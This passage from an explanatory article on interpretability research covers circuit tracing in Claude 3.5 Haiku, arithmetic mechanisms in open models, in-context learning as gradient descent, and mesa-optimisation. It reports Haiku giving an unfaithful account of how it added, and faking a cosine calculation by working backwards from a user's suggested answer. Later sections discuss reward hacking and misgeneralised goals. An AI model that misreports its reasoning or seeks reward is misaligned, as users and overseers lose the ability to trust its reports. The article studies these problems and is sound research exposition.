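| How the network's main parts combine | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on a number's size | 2 million | 70.2% |

The real accuracy was 99.9 per cent in every case. The shorter proofs guarantee less because they must assume that anything the explanation leaves out reduces accuracy as much as possible. A good explanation leaves out little, so it allows a short proof with a guarantee close to the real accuracy. Among proofs that used the same approximation, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that the approximation described better.

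*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends this method because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity. The method also offers some protection against the conversions that Sutter and colleagues studied, because a proof that relied on a complicated conversion would have to include all of the conversion's calculations and so would be longer.

A weak guarantee doesn't always mean the explanation is wrong. Small errors in different parts of a network often cancel, as they do among the units that share a frequency in modular addition, but a proof can't rely on this unless it shows why they cancel. In one of Gross and colleagues' attempts, approximating several matrices separately made the possible error so large that the guarantee was worthless, although the real error was small. They expect this to be a serious problem for larger networks. Even when a proof is short, another explanation might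 allow one just as short.

### What a claim should include

Several explanations can pass the same tests, so a claim about a learned solution should specify what the researchers tested and how closely the explanation fits. In the paper that uses the cash register to illustrate Marr's levels, He and colleagues also advise researchers to state which level their main claim is about. For the network that adds modulo 113, a careful claim could include the following.

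| Question | Answer for the modulo-113 network |
|---|---|
| Which inputs does it cover? | All 12,769 sums |
| How detailed is it? | The network adds angles at five frequencies. How attention and the relu units divide the multiplication is less certain. |
| How much does it explain? | A sum of five cosines accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. |
| Which tests has it passed? | Keeping only ten directions between the relu units and the scores preserves the answers, and deleting them destroys the network's ability to add. |

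*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that researchers should run the same analysis on networks with random weights. If an explanation fits those networks as well as it fits the trained one, it can't be describing something the trained network learned. Twenty random networks are enough for a basic statistical comparison. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found signs of a response. Similarly, the activations of a version of BERT with random weights appeared to be related to whether film reviews were positive or negative.

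The claim should also say what kind of conversion the researchers allowed and give any rival explanations they could not rule out. Otherwise, "the network forms x + y" could mean that one unit holds the sum, that a weighted sum of several units equals it, or only that a complicated conversion can produce it from the activations.

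## Finding learned solutions in large language models

The network that adds modulo 113 has one layer and one task, and researchers could run it on every possible input. A language model uses the same weights for arithmetic, poetry and medical questions, and has too many possible inputs to list. Researchers have still worked out parts of what some language models do. Much of the most detailed work is on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

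### More concepts than neurons

An obvious way to start is to collect the texts that activate a single unit, or neuron. In a language model, these texts are often a confusing mixture, because a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to *superposition*, meaning that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons.

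A network can do this by giving each concept a pattern of activity across several neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. Suppose two neurons have to represent three concepts, with the patterns

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

which point in directions 120 degrees apart. To read off how strongly a concept is present, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the two numbers in the concept's pattern, adds the results and applies relu.

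| Concepts present | Activations | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are perfect when one concept is present, weaker when two are, and useless when three are. This tradeoff is worthwhile if the concepts rarely occur together, which is usually the case in a language model because any one text involves only a tiny fraction of the concepts the model can represent. But we can no longer learn much from a single neuron, since an activation of −0.5 in the first neuron could mean B or C.

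### Replacing the neurons

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, deal with superposition by training a second network to imitate the feed-forward steps of the first. For Haiku, the largest version has 30 million units, which they call features. Its training minimises

(error in imitating the feed-forward outputs)² + λ · (penalty for active features)

where λ sets how much the penalty counts. Because of the penalty, only about 235 features are active at a typical token. The researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas, and another might promote the names of capital cities.

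To trace how Haiku produced a particular answer, the researchers build a *replacement model* for that prompt. It uses features instead of neurons, copies Haiku's attention pattern, and adds corrections for the features' errors, so its output is identical to Haiku's. With the attention pattern fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is the first feature's activation times a weight, so the researchers can draw a graph with an arrow for each effect. They delete the less important parts of the graph and group similar features by hand. The deletion typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes but only about a fifth of the explained behaviour.

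The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing activations in Haiku itself. For example, Haiku correctly gives Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised the answer, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from the same question asked about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Haiku seems to use both the two-step method and a shortcut.

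Although Haiku produces one token at a time, features for a possible last word of a rhyming couplet, such as "rabbit", are sometimes active before the second line begins. Lindsey and colleagues added features for a chosen word at that point in 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70 per cent of cases. They found such planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because Haiku doesn't always plan or because their features didn't capture some of the plans.

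### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contains parallel paths. One estimates the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. Another determines the last digit exactly. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" lead to a feature for that pair of digits, which leads to one for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two paths together give the right answer.

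Ameisen and colleagues call the feature for the pair of digits a lookup-table feature, because it works like an entry in a memorised addition table. They also explain why the network needs such an intermediate step. Before its threshold, a feature's input is a sum of contributions. If p(a) is the contribution of the first number and q(b) that of the second, then

[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

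Suppose a feature is active when its input is above zero, and each number in a sum adds a fixed amount to that input. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its inputs for those two sums have a positive total. Its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, because the same four numbers contribute. The feature must therefore be active for at least one of them too, so it can't respond only to sums of 5. For the same reason, a single unit can't compute exclusive or.

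The researchers checked the paths by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit path but left the approximate path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98, as we would expect if it now added 9 and 9 for the last digit. But when they reversed "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92. The experiments support the separation into two paths better than they support any exact account of what happens within each.

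Haiku also uses these features outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 and 9 is active in some academic citations, just before the year of publication. In one example, the volume number is 36 and the year before the journal's first volume is 1959, so the volume appeared in 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. Haiku learned both citations and sums by being trained to predict text, and it came to use some of the same features for both.

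### The method Haiku describes

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same features as before, including the path for approximate size, which was missing from the reply.

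The description is partly right, since both methods add 6 and 9, and the researchers couldn't rule out that Haiku also carries a 1 somewhere their tools can't detect. But the description leaves out a path that influences the answer, and the researchers found no sign of the step-by-step procedure it gives.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" attributes the mismatch between Haiku's explanation of addition and its actual calculation to how Haiku learned each. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, most of which presumably describe the school method, but it learned to add because adding improved its predictions. This process doesn't require the explanation to match the calculation.

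In another case, Haiku wrote out its reasoning before its final answer. The problem was to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, as though it had calculated it, but the correct value is about 0.76. The graph shows that Haiku had worked backwards, dividing the suggested answer by 5. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 moved its response away from 0.8, and when the researchers suggested a different final answer, the written steps led to that answer instead. On a similar problem that needed the square root of 64, Haiku always got 8, whatever the user suggested.

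A model's account of its own method can therefore be accurate, as with the square root, or inaccurate, as with the cosine, and readers can't tell which from the wording. The account isn't evidence about the method unless someone checks it. Some checks don't require access to the weights. For example, anyone can change the suggested answer and see whether the calculation the model reports changes too. This can expose a false account, but it can't show what the model did instead.

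### A helix or a bag of heuristics

Other researchers have studied addition in models with public weights and described it quite differently. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that three such models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, use a version of the Clock, the method of adding by rotation that small networks learn for modular addition. They found that the activations for a number a fit a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and

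cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

A circle stretched along a line makes a helix, so they call this shape a generalised helix. The model can add two numbers by adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives the following:

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | Answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd numbers |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | Multiples of 5 |
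| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Numbers ending in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95, 195 and so on |

As in the modulo-113 network, using several circles guards against small errors. The numbers 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart on the T = 100 circle but on opposite sides of the T = 2 circle.

To test the idea, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the activations for the sum's first number with those for another number, and measured how much this raised the score of the answer to the new sum. The other number's real activations raised it by 8.34, the fitted helix alone by 7.21, a standard statistical summary of the activations by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses. Attention heads, mainly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers' helices together at the last token. Feed-forward steps in layers 14 to 18 then build the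 helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the angles, which is also the least certain part of the account for the modulo-113 network.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had already studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3, and reached a conclusion that sounds like the opposite. They say the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. Each important neuron responds to a simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. For 226 − 68, one neuron responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and others respond to other properties of the numbers. No single neuron determines the answer, but their combined effect gives 158 the highest score.

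In Llama3-8B, 200 neurons in each of the later layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic, and a program matched 91 per cent of them to a pattern that people had defined. Deleting all the neurons for one kind of pattern lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and lowered it less on other problems. Accuracy did not fall to zero, partly because neurons for other patterns still contributed to the right answer.

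Nikankin and colleagues also studied how the heuristics arise, using versions of Pythia-6.9B saved at different stages of training. The heuristics accumulated gradually, and even in the earliest version that was good at arithmetic, deleting 25 of the relevant neurons per layer destroyed nearly all its accuracy. They saw no sign that the heuristics had replaced an earlier method, unlike in the small network, where rotation replaced memorisation.

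The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 follows a simple rule, but its activity also repeats with a period of 10, so it can be part of a circular representation. Ameisen and colleagues found features resembling the heuristics in Haiku, and they regard the approximate and exact paths as essentially low- and high-precision versions of the helix method. They add that waves don't describe some features well, such as those that respond to answers starting with particular digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the Clock may be one of several methods the models use together, and Nikankin and colleagues call the waves a partial view of a more complex mechanism.

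*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the two accounts can describe the same neurons. The 28 neurons that Llama-3.1-8B uses to add numbers, months and weekdays fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron responds to its own pattern of inputs, as a heuristic would, and adds an arrow to the circle for its period. The arrows in a group add up to one that points to the answer on that circle. Deleting all 28 neurons reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 per cent, while deleting all the other neurons in the same layer reduced it only to 86 per cent.

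Feucht and colleagues also found that Llama works out the month six months after August by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does not move halfway round a circle of months, although it represents the months on one. When the researchers transferred the relevant activations from this question to an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14. When they did the same with month questions that Llama had answered incorrectly, it gave the correct sum in 63 per cent of cases. The wrong answers alone would not have shown that in these cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

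Whether all this counts as an algorithm again depends on how much detail the word includes. The accounts agree that these models combine several partial constraints on the answer, and none of them found the school method of working from right to left and carrying. They mostly concern numbers short enough to be a single token. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B whose internal representation of sums had improved, but whose accuracy still collapsed when the numbers had more digits. So a model can represent short numbers well on circles without having a general procedure for addition. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes the mechanisms as debated, and proposes that models represent carrying by a continuous quantity that they round imperfectly.

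### Where to break a line

Many documents in a language model's training data have lines of limited width. To predict where a line ends, a model has to determine whether the next word will fit. People can see this at a glance, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, worked out much of how Haiku does it. Alexander cited this mechanism in his argument about next-token prediction.

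In one example, lines can have up to 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With its space and full stop, the word needs 10 characters, but only 8 are left, so Haiku starts a new line. Haiku can do this for widths from 15 to 150 characters, and usually predicts the breaks correctly by the third line.

The researchers first looked for the number of characters so far in Haiku's activations. A linear probe predicted it with an R² of 0.985. The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, rather than along the straight line that the probe's accuracy might suggest. Ten features each respond to a different range of counts and together cover the curve. We can therefore describe the same mechanism using either ten features or a single curve.

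The curve makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. An attention head compares two vectors by multiplying them. If the count i and the width k were single numbers, their product would just increase with both. Suppose instead that they are points on a circle, at the angles iθ and kθ, and the head first rotates the count by dθ. The product is then

cos((i + d − k)θ)

which is highest when exactly d characters are left, whatever the width of the line. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but Gurnee and colleagues found heads that rotate it in this way. One head isn't enough, because its output is nearly the same for 5 remaining characters as for 17. Several heads with different values of d give a clear result together.

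Haiku represents the length of the next word in directions almost perpendicular to those for the space remaining on the line, so the last step needs only a flat boundary to separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. Attention heads in the first two layers estimate the number of characters on the line so far. They base the estimate on the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and correct it for unusually long or short tokens.

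Deleting the six dimensions that represent the count greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. Replacing the count with a different one changed whether Haiku broke the line. The researchers also created the equivalent of optical illusions by inserting characters that divert the relevant attention heads and disrupt the count. They did not work out how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate.

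This task is literally next-token prediction, but nobody could have derived the mechanism from it, since a network could keep count in many other ways. Later work on other models also suggests that the solution isn't inevitable. Sinii and Balagansky (2026) report in *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* that a model's size alone doesn't determine how well it predicts line breaks. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models on four other tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. They found such curves when the model could compute the quantity from individual tokens. When it had to combine information from different positions or extract meaning, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

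### How much researchers can explain

The Haiku examples are successes that the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even for those prompts they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. Other measurements show that the features are an incomplete substitute for the neurons.

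| Measurement | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error in imitating the feed-forward outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 30 million features | 21.7% |
| Error in imitating the feed-forward outputs | An 18-layer test model, 10 million features | About 11.5% |
| Same most likely next token when features replace neurons, without corrections | The 18-layer test model | 50% of prompts |

The 50 per cent figure comes from prompts that the test model answered correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence, so it leaves out the easiest predictions. When the researchers trace a prompt, their corrections make the outputs match exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. In one case, a user had disguised a request for malicious software with odd capitals and scrambled letters. Haiku refused, but the graph consisted almost entirely of corrections at the disguised words, so the researchers could not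 tell how Haiku had recognised the request.

The method also copies the model's attention patterns without explaining them, although attention is sometimes central to how the model does the task. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces its answer, B, only to the letter B in the list of options and the tokens after it. The graph doesn't show how Haiku determined that 1945 was correct. The researchers had to investigate separately to find features that respond to the correct option and influence the choice.

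Features can also be too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". They found no feature that was active in all twelve, because different features promoted the word in different contexts. Using more features reduces the error but tends to make this problem worse.

A more basic problem is that the replacement model may reach the right output through different steps. Suppose that in the original, A activates B and B activates C. If a single feature for A can contribute directly to C, the replacement can skip B and produce the same output with fewer active features, which its training rewards. *cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful*, a post on LessWrong, describes this happening in a small network whose true computation the researchers knew, and gives preliminary evidence of similar discrepancies in language models.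 Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk and measured how well the replacement predicts the effects of changes to the original. The predictions were fairly good one layer after a change, but the errors grew considerably over later layers. This adds to the general problem that several explanations can pass the same tests, and it is why the experiments on Haiku itself matter more than the graphs.

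*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, says that "we don't understand how models do most of the things they do". The work from 2026 has identified more individual mechanisms, but most of what models do is still not understood. Much of this work studies curves and circles in activations, as the research on months and line breaks does. *Belief Manifolds and How to Steer Along Them* (2026) mentions four such studies that the company Goodfire had published by May. A geometric description can be much shorter than a graph of features, but researchers usually need to guess which quantity to look for. This is easier for a number of characters than for something like the tone of a letter.

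Another option is to change the training so that the network learns a method people can recognise. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned to multiply four-digit numbers with a space before each digit of the answer. The network used the position of the space to represent the amount carried into the next digit. According to the paper, this is consistent with the heuristics in large language models, because their training data never required them to carry systematically. The result shows how much a change of format can help, but it comes from a small network with one task, and it doesn't make an existing language model easier to interpret.

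Researchers can also try to explain only part of a model. To find out whether Haiku's cosine depended on the user's suggested answer, Lindsey and colleagues only had to trace and test one dependency. They present their cases as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, but do not guarantee that the same mechanisms operate elsewhere. They also chose the cosine problem with a clear idea of what they would find, and have not shown that the method would work as well for someone without one.

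## Networks that learn or pursue goals while they run

A language model's weights stay the same while people use it, but it can still learn a new task during a conversation. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", a model will usually continue with "slow", although the prompt never mentions opposites. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It makes the four levels harder to distinguish, because the learned solution may itself contain a way of learning. Goals cause a similar difficulty, because a network trained on one objective may itself pursue an objective, which may or may not be the same one.

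### One gradient step inside an attention layer

A network with fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure if the procedure changes activations instead of weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) constructs a simple attention layer that does this.

Suppose a prompt contains the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), each an input x with its correct answer y, followed by the new input 3. One way to answer is to fit the formula y = w·x to the examples by gradient descent, starting from w = 0. With half the sum of the squared errors as the loss,

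L = ½ · [ (w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² ]

the slope at w = 0 is 1·(0 − 2) + 2·(0 − 4) = −10. A step of size 0.2 therefore raises w to 2, and the fitted formula predicts 6 for the input 3. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the errors instead of adding them up, so in their version the same step has size 0.4.)

The attention layer gets the same answer without changing any weight. It uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax and multiplies each value directly by its score. Each token holds the x and y of an example. The key and query matrices pick out x, and the value matrix picks out y, so the query for the new input is 3.

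| Example | Key | Value | Score (key × query) | Value × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| (2, 4) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 24 |

The last column adds up to 30, and the output matrix multiplies this by 0.2, which gives 6. The two methods agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order:

0.2 · (1·2 + 2·4) · 3 = 0.2 · (2·(1·3) + 4·(2·3)) = 6

If the examples were (1, 3) and (2, 6), the same layer with the same weights would predict 9.

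The layer never has to compute w. We could equally describe it as adding up the known answers, each weighted by how similar its input is to the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues note that this resembles an older statistical method called kernel smoothing. For a single step from zero, both descriptions give the same output for every prompt, so choosing between them is partly a matter of convenience.

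The step size works well only for inputs of a certain size. With the examples (2, 4) and (3, 6), one step with step size 0.2 gives w = 5.2, so the prediction for the input 3 is 15.6 instead of 6.

### Training a layer to take the step

The construction proves that suitable weights exist. To test whether training reaches them, von Oswald and colleagues used Adam to train a single linear attention layer on random tasks. Each task had its own linear rule. The layer received examples of the rule, usually ten with ten input numbers each, and had to predict the answer for a new input. No task was repeated, so memorising particular rules would not have helped.

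The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size. Its weights also matched the construction after a correction for scale, and a layer with the average of the trained and constructed weights had the same loss as either. On inputs larger than those in training, the trained layer and the gradient step got worse to the same extent. These shared errors are good evidence that the two use the same method.

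The match with gradient descent was less simple in larger networks. Networks with two or five layers did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps. They behaved like a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step, but the researchers had to fit extra settings to show this. With five layers, the simple averaging of weights no longer worked. The match was worse with softmax attention, which ordinary transformers use. When x and y arrived in separate tokens, a two-layer network apparently used its first layer to join each input to its answer, and its performance matched one gradient step instead of two.

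For the single layer, there are now two sets of levels, one inside the other.

| Level | Training the layer | Answering one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Linear attention | y = w·x |
| Training problem | Random linear tasks, scored by squared error | The two examples, scored by squared error |
| Training algorithm | Adam | One gradient step from zero |
| Learned solution | The procedure in the column to the right | y = 2x |

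"It learns by gradient descent" could refer to either column. The code shows that Adam trained the layer, but researchers had to test the trained weights to show that the layer itself takes a gradient step.

### Whether language models do the same

Language models learn from ordinary text, which contains few lists of regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) accept that, for suitable tasks, some weights make a transformer carry out gradient descent, but they found several reasons to doubt that pretraining on text produces such weights.

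One reason is that the key and query matrices in the construction are far sparser than those in a real model such as LLaMA-7B. They only pick out x, so nearly all their entries are zero, and in a model that large the share of zeros would be over 99.99 per cent. This is fairly weak evidence, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match the construction, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

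Changing the order of the examples is a better test. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order because it sums their gradients. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight examples of classifying news stories in ten different orders. Its output probabilities varied considerably, and more than when they trained the model on the examples with SGD or Adam. The model therefore can't have been carrying out the exact procedure in the construction, although it might do something similar that gives some positions more weight.

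Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the same examples it had seen in prompts and compared the ten most probable next tokens. The fine-tuned and prompted models' lists overlapped less than those of two prompted models that had seen the examples in different orders. On four classification tasks, fine-tuning with eight examples gave accuracies of 36 to 49 per cent. Fine-tuning with 512 examples gave 65 to 75 per cent, comparable to the prompted model's accuracy with far fewer examples. The researchers suggest that a prompted model may recognise a task it already knows from pretraining, whereas fine-tuning on a few examples tends to overfit. They could not test every smaller model that the weights might contain, so some form of gradient descent could still occur in one they did not test.

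More direct evidence comes from *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), which compared the effects of deleting two kinds of attention head in 12 language models. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and copy what came next. Function-vector heads produce activations that encode the task, something like "give the opposite" in the first example. Learning from a few examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models. Many of these heads started as induction heads and changed during training. An encoding of the task fits the idea that models recognise tasks, but the heads must still compute that encoding from the examples, and deleting them does not show how.

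Another line of work describes the effect of any prompt as a change to the weights. Suppose a feed-forward step multiplies its input by 4, and a prompt changes that input from 2 to 3. The result changes from 8 to 12, but we would also get 12 by leaving the input at 2 and changing the weight to 6. For a matrix W, the corresponding change is

W′ = W + W·(z′ − z)·zᵀ / (z·z)

where z is the input without the prompt and z′ the input with it. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved an equivalence of this kind for a simple transformer block. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, extended it to the designs of current models, which need a further correction for information that bypasses the feed-forward step. In one test, they asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, for a weather forecast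 for Mars from a slightly annoyed robot. With the changed weights and no prompt, the model produced exactly the same forecast, provided the calculation was precise enough.

This equivalence is exact, but it doesn't show that the model contains a learning algorithm. To calculate the new weights, we first have to run the model with the prompt, and we have to repeat this for every token. Infinitely many changes to the weights would have the same effect. Goldwaser and colleagues can write their changes as steps of gradient descent on a specially constructed loss, but they say this doesn't imply that the transformer runs gradient descent. An exact fit is not enough to show that the rewriting explains the model, since complicated conversions could also match algorithms to random networks.

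*In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2026) extends the comparison to reinforcement learning but does not settle it. Kaneko and Baldwin studied prompts that contain earlier answers with scores. They proved that attention can combine these answers much as a reinforcement learning algorithm would, though the match is exact only under simplifying conditions. In real models, they found that attention correlated strongly with the scores and that outputs shifted towards high-scoring answers.

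*Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) reports that updating models by real gradient descent while they processed a document reduced the loss by 5 to 20 per cent in models with softmax attention. The updated models also outperformed ones that could attend to the whole text. In hybrid models with linear attention, the reduction was under 1 per cent, which the paper attributes to a recurrent state that already adapts to the text. So reading a document with softmax attention does not seem to provide everything that gradient descent on it would. The small effect in the hybrid models is harder to interpret, because the same update method might have suited them less well. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, lists the mechanism of in-context learning as an open question.

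### A learned agent and a learning agent

In-context learning also complicates comparisons between models and people. *A learned agent is not the same as a learning agent*, a LessWrong post, responds to the remark that children learn language from much less data than ChatGPT. It argues that this comparison confuses the algorithm that produced ChatGPT with the one ChatGPT runs. On this view, training corresponds to evolution, and ChatGPT's own learning consists of using earlier parts of a conversation.

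The author later withdrew most of the post after reading the comments and thinking more about in-context learning. A closing list of mistakes also includes an oversimplified picture of human learning and a lack of good evidence that children need so much help from evolution. One commenter had argued that people acquire nearly all their knowledge during their lives, while a prompt holds far less information than the weights, which would make a prompt more like short-term memory than like a childhood. The author now takes the distinctions between kinds of learning less seriously, and sees them as features of particular solutions rather than of the problem.

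The title of the post remains true, since training can produce a network that learns nothing when it runs. But a learned agent can also learn while it runs. It still matters whether a claim is about learning during training or learning at run time. If a user tells a model their dog's name, the name is in the activations and doesn't affect the next conversation unless a program supplies it again, whereas a fact learned in training is in the weights and is available in every conversation.

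### Training objectives and learned objectives

Gradient descent is a search for weights with a low loss. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) ask what happens if this search produces a network that also searches. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or something similar for ones that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because its designer did the searching.

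*Risks from Learned Optimization* calls the loss or reward used in training the *base objective*. If the trained network is itself an optimiser, the paper calls it a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective* (mesa is Greek for "below"). A mesa-optimiser is the whole network, not a separate agent inside it. Many networks have no mesa-objective. An image classifier, for instance, can sort photographs accurately without searching for anything.

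Von Oswald and colleagues called their trained transformers mesa-optimisers, but the single attention layer is a borderline case. It moves its prediction in the direction gradient descent would, without calculating errors for different candidates or comparing them. A network can therefore run a step of a learning algorithm without pursuing a goal the way a program that plans chess moves does.

Whether a network is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, so behaviour alone can't show whether it is one. Hubinger and colleagues note that we can always find an objective that an object's behaviour maximises, as a bottle cap maximises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. Even when a network clearly has a goal, its behaviour in training may fit several. In their example, an agent earns a reward for reaching a door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red, so its goal could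 be to reach doors or to reach red things.

| What the agent reaches | Score if the objective is doors | Score if the objective is red things |
|---|---|---|
| A red door | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that isn't a door | 0 | 1 |

Training includes only the first row, so both objectives earn full reward. In a maze with blue doors, an agent that seeks doors would still do what its designers wanted, while one that seeks red things would skilfully go to the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues call the problem of making a learned objective match the training objective *inner alignment*. Their distinction doesn't settle which of the two agents training will produce, or whether it will instead produce an agent with a set of habits for mazes and no objective.

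A similar case occurred in CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right rather than to seek the coin. The two behaviours differ only when the coin is somewhere else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites this as a famous example of a model that does the right thing for the wrong reason. The experiment, which predates current language models, shows that good performance in training doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour elsewhere. It is weaker evidence of a mesa-objective, because an agent could run right out of habit, without comparing possible plans.

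### What reward does during training

Since reinforcement learning maximises reward, it may seem to follow that a trained network seeks reward. But the reward need not be part of the network's input or output. In a basic policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, the reward appears only in the formula for changing the weights:

change in weights = η · reward · (slope of ln q)

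where q is the probability the network gave to the action it took. A positive reward makes that action more likely in similar situations, and a larger reward makes the change bigger. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward or to prefer it to other things.

Suppose a robot gets a reward whenever it waters a dry plant. Training strengthens the computations that led it to water the plant, which might be ones that recognise dry soil and guide the robot to the tap. Training would strengthen a computation that searches for ways to trigger the reward signal only if that computation was already influencing what the robot did.

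Training favours whatever earns the most reward, but it does not necessarily favour a robot that seeks reward over one that wants healthy plants. If watering plants always earns the reward and nothing else does, both robots earn the same amount. Training can distinguish them only in situations where what is good for the plants differs from what earns the most reward. For example, if splashing the moisture sensor also earns a reward, a reward-seeking robot that tries this in training will score higher.

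The argument is weaker for language models than for a robot that starts with random weights. Pretraining text contains discussions of tests, graders and rewards, so a model may already be able to reason about its grader when reinforcement learning begins. Training could then strengthen that reasoning. Knowing that developers trained a model with rewards isn't enough to tell whether it seeks reward. That depends on which computations occur during training and how well each one is rewarded.

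### Which behaviours spread

Researchers have begun to turn this into quantitative predictions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does so for GRPO, a method that has a model write several responses to a prompt and scores them relative to one another. A behaviour's weight, on a logarithmic scale, grows in each batch by

Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where π is the share of responses that show the behaviour, Ā is how much better than the rest of the group those responses score on average, and κη is a constant for the training recipe. If two behaviours both have an Ā of 1, one that appears in half the responses gains 50 times as much per batch as one that appears in 1 per cent.

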